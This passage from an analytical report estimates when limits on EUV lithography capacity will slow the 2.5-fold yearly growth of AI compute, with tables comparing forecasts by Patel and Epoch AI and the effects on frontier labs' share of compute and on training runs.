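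Akimitsu gives leading-edge lithography 10,000 points on an index of market concentration, the highest possible score, and says it has few or no ready substitutes. That is accurate for the machine, which has only one supplier. But the index measures how many suppliers a market has, and buyers who can't get more EUV capacity could still buy coarser chips. Making chips at 7 nm is a workaround that would probably add between 1 and 5 percent to the world's new compute in 2030 using existing lines. It could add up to 30 percent if a crash programme found enough memory and EUV output came in at the low end. No rival lithography machine is likely to matter by then. The claim that there is "no obvious workaround" is therefore too strong for chips in general, but close to right for keeping compute growing 2.5-fold a year.

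Timing also makes the 7 nm route harder. Designers settle most of a chip's design one to three years before production, so work on a 7 nm chip for 2030 has to start between 2027 and 2029. They would have to commit before knowing how severe the EUV shortage will be, and reserve memory that they might use more profitably with 3 nm dies.

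## What a limit on chip supply means for forecasts of AI progress

Sales of AI compute can't keep growing 2.5-fold a year if EUV capacity grows by only 20 to 30 percent a year and 7 nm chips add little. The growth trend would reach the EUV limit in about 2029, though growth will probably start to slow before then. The slowdown should affect the leading AI labs later than other buyers, because the labs still use only part of the world's compute.

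### When the trend meets the ceiling

In August 2026, Patel estimated in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* that the world would add 30 gigawatts of AI capacity in 2026. Chipmakers are on course to sell about 33 million H100e this year, or 1.1 million per gigawatt. OpenAI's fleet, which includes older chips, had about 0.9 million per gigawatt at the end of 2025, so the estimate looks reasonable. Epoch AI calculates that running every AI chip sold through 2025 at full load would take about 30 gigawatts, so this year's additions would roughly double the total.

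Compute grows faster than power use because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI found in 2024 that the rated speed per watt of GPUs used for AI training had risen about 1.28-fold a year since 2010. OpenAI's fleet improved slightly faster, from about 515,000 H100 equivalents per gigawatt at the end of 2023 to 917,000 two years later, or 1.33-fold a year. The starting figure is rough because OpenAI rounded its 2023 capacity to 0.2 gigawatts. If efficiency improves 1.28-fold a year, power capacity must grow 1.95-fold a year for compute to grow 2.5-fold, and 2.3-fold for compute to grow threefold.

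Let $A$ be the gigawatts added in 2026, $C$ the ceiling, $g$ the yearly growth in new compute and $e$ the yearly gain in efficiency. The trend reaches the ceiling after

$$t = \frac{\ln(C/A)}{\ln(g/e)}$$

years. In March Patel put the ceiling at 200 gigawatts a year by 2030 if EUV machines made only AI chips. With $A = 30$, $C = 200$, $g = 2.5$ and $e = 1.28$, the answer is 2.8 years. Counting from the middle of 2026, additions would reach a rate of 200 gigawatts a year in spring 2029. The table changes one assumption at a time.

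| Assumption | Trend reaches the ceiling |
|---|---|
| Base case | spring 2029 |
| New compute grows 3-fold a year | autumn 2028 |
| New compute grows 2-fold a year | autumn 2030 |
| Efficiency improves 1.43-fold a year, as in OpenAI's fleet in 2025 | end of 2029 |
| 26 gigawatts added in 2026 | mid-2029 |
| Ceiling of 100 gigawatts (AI gets half of the exposures) | spring 2028 |
| Ceiling of 300 gigawatts (busier machines) | end of 2029 |
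| Ceiling of 470 gigawatts (nearly every improvement works) | summer 2030 |

Doubling the limit on chip supply means the trend reaches it only about a year later, because the trend nearly doubles every year. Cutting annual growth from threefold to twofold has a larger effect, a delay of two years.

A fixed ceiling is too high for the years before 2030, because ASML will not yet have delivered all the machines. The next table calculates the maximum output for each year from the number of machines at the start of that year and Patel's rate of output per machine. It compares this maximum with the output the trend requires and with Patel's August forecast.

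| Year | Maximum if AI got every machine (GW) | Needed for 2.5-fold growth (GW) | Patel's forecast (GW) | Forecast as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 95 | 30 | 30 | 32% |
| 2027 | 114 | 59 | 50 | 44% |
| 2028 | 139 | 114 | 70 | 50% |
| 2029 | 173 | 223 | 90–100 | 52–58% |

To stay on trend, AI would need about four fifths of all EUV exposures in 2028 and more than the total available in 2029. Faster machines would delay the point when AI needs more exposures than exist from about the end of 2028 to spring 2029. Patel's forecast implies that AI takes about half of the exposures from 2028 on, and he described 80 gigawatts in 2028 as an upper bound. On his figures, new compute grows about 2.1-fold in 2027, 1.8-fold in 2028 and 1.7-fold in 2029. Growth would therefore slow gradually from 2027 instead of stopping suddenly when it reaches the EUV limit.

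Chips go into service seven to ten months after their logic dies are finished, so if a shortage of EUV exposures began in 2028, most of its effect on data centres would come in 2029.

A lack of money could stop the trend before a shortage of EUV machines does. At Patel's figure of $50 billion per gigawatt, 200 gigawatts a year would cost $10 trillion, close to a tenth of the world's output. He estimates that even 100 gigawatts a year would cost $7 to $10 trillion, including the buildings and power plants companies would need for later years.

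The ceiling doesn't cover chips whose logic is made without EUV. Patel thinks China could add 50 gigawatts of chips in 2029, with about as much compute as 20 gigawatts of American chips, or roughly 45 million H100e. Some of those would be foreign chips, which may explain why his estimate is so much higher than Epoch AI's estimate of 12 to 18 million H100e for Huawei in 2030.

### The leading labs' share of world compute

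The labs that train the most advanced models can increase their compute faster than the world's supply grows for as long as they can take compute from other users. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the compute in service at the end of 2025, and that the five labs with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta) probably used less than half in total.

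In September Epoch AI published estimates for each lab, which add up to about 6.1 million H100e. That is 38 percent of the world's working compute if new chips take one quarter to go into service, or 51 percent if they take two. The Google DeepMind estimate is especially uncertain, with a range of 1 to 2.5 million H100e, because Google doesn't disclose how much compute the lab gets.

Much of the remaining compute belongs to companies that could rent more of it to the labs. Five hyperscalers owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google says about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business, and Meta uses a large part of its own to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Much of the compute that cloud companies rent out is under long-term contract, so the labs may have to buy out other customers.

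Epoch AI illustrates how quickly this room could run out. Suppose two labs have 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple their own every year, while the world's total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year. It doubles in two and a half years, and after five it reaches

$$0.2 \times \left(\tfrac{4}{3}\right)^5 \approx 84\ \text{percent},$$

which Epoch AI rounds to about 80. If the world's total grew only 2.6-fold a year, as it did in the latest measurement, the two labs would reach half of it in about two years instead of three. Slower growth in the world's supply therefore uses up the labs' room sooner.

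Patel's figures suggest that in 2028 OpenAI and Anthropic could need more new computing power than the whole world adds. He expects each lab to have more than 5 gigawatts at the end of 2026, and Dwarkesh Patel put it at close to 6. If both then tripled their power every year, as OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025, their total would rise from 12 gigawatts to 36 at the end of 2027 and 108 at the end of 2028. They would need 24 of the 50 gigawatts that the world adds in 2027, which matches Patel's forecast that they will take 40 to 50 percent. In 2028 they would need 72 gigawatts, and he expects the world to add 70.

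Patel calls a combined 100 gigawatts by the end of 2028 "a very aggressive goal". He thinks the labs would have to pay $25 to $50 million a year for each megawatt, up from $10 to $15 million now. Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million a year per megawatt. It could therefore afford the lower end of that range, but only if its models stay well ahead of cheaper ones.

Once the labs use most of the world's compute, their compute can't grow faster than the industry's total for long. Epoch AI calculates that sustaining fourfold growth would then require AI capital spending to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers that feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

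### Why published forecasts disagree

In August 2024 Epoch AI examined whether training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It concluded that a run of $2 \times 10^{29}$ operations would probably be feasible by then, as much larger than GPT-4's as GPT-4's was than GPT-2's. The researchers estimated the largest run that power, chip production, training data and communication delays would each allow. They thought power would limit growth first, followed by chip production.

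The researchers' power forecast already looks far too low. They expected American AI data centres to have about 30 gigawatts by 2030, based mainly on utilities' plans and data-centre forecasts. Patel says 70 percent of new AI power capacity is now in the United States, which comes to 21 gigawatts in 2026 alone. The researchers did allow for more power if a company paid for new plants three to five years ahead, and a few sites have since built on-site gas plants faster than that.

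The chip forecast has held up better. In its middle case, a single lab could devote about 100 million H100e to training, enough for a run of $9 \times 10^{29}$ operations. If supply grows as Patel expects, the world will have about 470 million H100e at the end of 2029. A lab with a quarter of that would have nearly 120 million, so even the slower growth he expects would allow the run that Epoch AI called feasible.

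The largest training run needs surprisingly little of the world's supply. Epoch AI started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which used 27 megawatts, and considered a run 5,000 times larger. By 2030 it expected chips to be four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double that gain, and training runs to last three times as long. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would draw about

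$$27\ \text{MW} \times \frac{5000}{24} \approx 6\ \text{gigawatts}.$$

In later work, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs of 2030 would use 4 to 16 gigawatts. Even 16 gigawatts is only 8 percent of what Patel's ceiling would let chipmakers add in one year. This helps explain why Epoch AI concluded, in a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, that the obstacles to scaling until 2030 could probably be overcome. The International AI Safety Report 2026 also concluded that chip limits were unlikely to stop the largest models from growing before 2030.

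Forecasts of a lab's total compute are more pessimistic. In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI argued that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time, because a lab first has to wait for data centres, then for power plants and finally for new fabs. Investors also want to see returns from one stage before they pay for the next. OpenAI's compute spending was growing about 2.2-fold a year, which pointed to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch AI's best guess was that longer lead times would delay it to about 2035, though it said the effect could be half as large. So far OpenAI has sped up instead, and it plans to triple its compute spending in 2026. But the longest lead times in the essay are for new fabs, which the industry is only now waiting for.

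| Forecast | What it covers | Outlook | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | largest training run | $2 \times 10^{29}$ operations feasible by 2030 | companies are willing to pay |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | one lab's total compute | trillion-dollar cluster slips from 2030 to 2035 | investors wait for returns at each stage |
| Patel, March 2026 | world's yearly additions | at most 200 gigawatts by 2030 | output of each EUV machine |
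| Patel, August 2026 | world's yearly additions | 90–100 gigawatts in 2029 | suppliers respond slowly to high prices |

The last assumption is the most contested. Dwarkesh Patel estimated that about $6 billion of fab equipment and buildings could make a gigawatt of AI chips every year, and that each gigawatt now earns about $100 billion a year. Over five years, the first year's chips would earn revenue for five years, the second year's for four, and so on, for a total of 15 gigawatt-years or $1.5 trillion. He found it hard to believe that nobody would spend a small part of that on making more mirrors for ASML.

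Dylan Patel agreed that $10 billion for Zeiss would change its output, but didn't expect anyone to provide it before 2029. He said that demand signals take years to travel down the supply chain, and that Zeiss had only recently accepted that it needed to make enough mirrors for 100 machines a year. He expected ASML to build about 100 machines in 2030, but ASML was already considering more than that for 2028, so he probably underestimated how far suppliers had responded.

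### What would slow down

The table shows how far the installed stock would fall behind the trend if Patel's forecast is right. It converts his gigawatts into H100e, assuming 1.1 million H100e per gigawatt in 2026 and a 1.28-fold efficiency gain each year. For 2030, it assumes additions level off at 100 gigawatts, though Patel thinks they could keep rising.

| End of year | Stock if sales grow 2.5-fold a year (million H100e) | Stock on Patel's forecast (million H100e) | Growth of the stock on his forecast | Delay behind the trend |
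|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 137 | 123 | 2.3× | 1 month |
| 2028 | 345 | 250 | 2.0× | 4 months |
| 2029 | 865 | 469 | 1.9× | 8 months |
| 2030 | 2,165 | 764 | 1.6× | 14 months |

At the end of 2029 the world would have a little over half the compute that the trend predicts, which would put it only eight months behind. The delay would grow every year the limit lasted. Epoch AI therefore sees no reason to expect AI progress to stall in 2029, but it still expects the growth in compute that has driven this progress to slow.

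A long slowdown would affect the largest training runs more. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the compute used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, mainly because developers built larger clusters. Epoch AI puts recent growth for leading language models at about fivefold a year. The largest run it knew of, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations. A run 400 times larger, at $2 \times 10^{29}$ operations, would come in 2029 if compute kept growing fivefold a year, and in about 2032 if growth slowed to 2.5-fold.

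Labs can postpone that slowdown by giving training runs a larger share of their compute. Patel says labs have been using about half of their compute for research, a tenth for developing the final models and 40 percent for serving customers. By his account, Anthropic had several gigawatts in total but used less than 200 megawatts for about two months to pre-train its Mythos model (pre-training is the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text). Raising the share for final models from a tenth to a half would allow one more year of fivefold growth, consistent with Epoch AI's estimate that reallocation could sustain the pace for one or two years. However, coordinating chips at several sites is difficult, and moving chips to the final run leaves fewer for experiments or customers.

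Better algorithms can be useful without more chips. According to Epoch AI, the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Chip performance per dollar has improved only 1.3-fold to 1.5-fold a year, so most of the drop must come from smaller models, better software and lower profit margins. But researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, and Epoch AI argued in its essay on lead times that scarce compute would make them harder to find. How much a chip limit would slow AI progress depends heavily on how much algorithmic progress relies on compute, which none of these forecasts measures.

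Scarcity would also change who gets compute. Patel says a company can currently rent a rack of Blackwell chips, run an open model such as Kimi, and earn more than the $10 to $15 million a year that each megawatt costs. If the price rose to $25 million, many of these businesses would lose money and the labs could rent the compute instead. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has already sold compute to Anthropic and Google for $25 to $40 million per megawatt. Patel still expects most compute to sell for less than $20 million at the end of 2027, because builders usually need a signed customer before they can borrow.

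Epoch AI argues in its study of token demand that users pushed to smaller models by high prices are unlikely to lose capabilities they already have, because those models are quickly catching up with today's best ones.

Patel also expects the labs to use a growing share of their compute for research, even as each megawatt earns more from customers, because they value better models more than immediate profit. He admits that few people agree. Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI show the opposite shift between 2024 and 2025, when research and training fell to about half of its compute. Patel says Anthropic has moved towards research since then. He infers this from its revenue growing more slowly while its compute kept rising, but a slowdown in demand would produce the same pattern.
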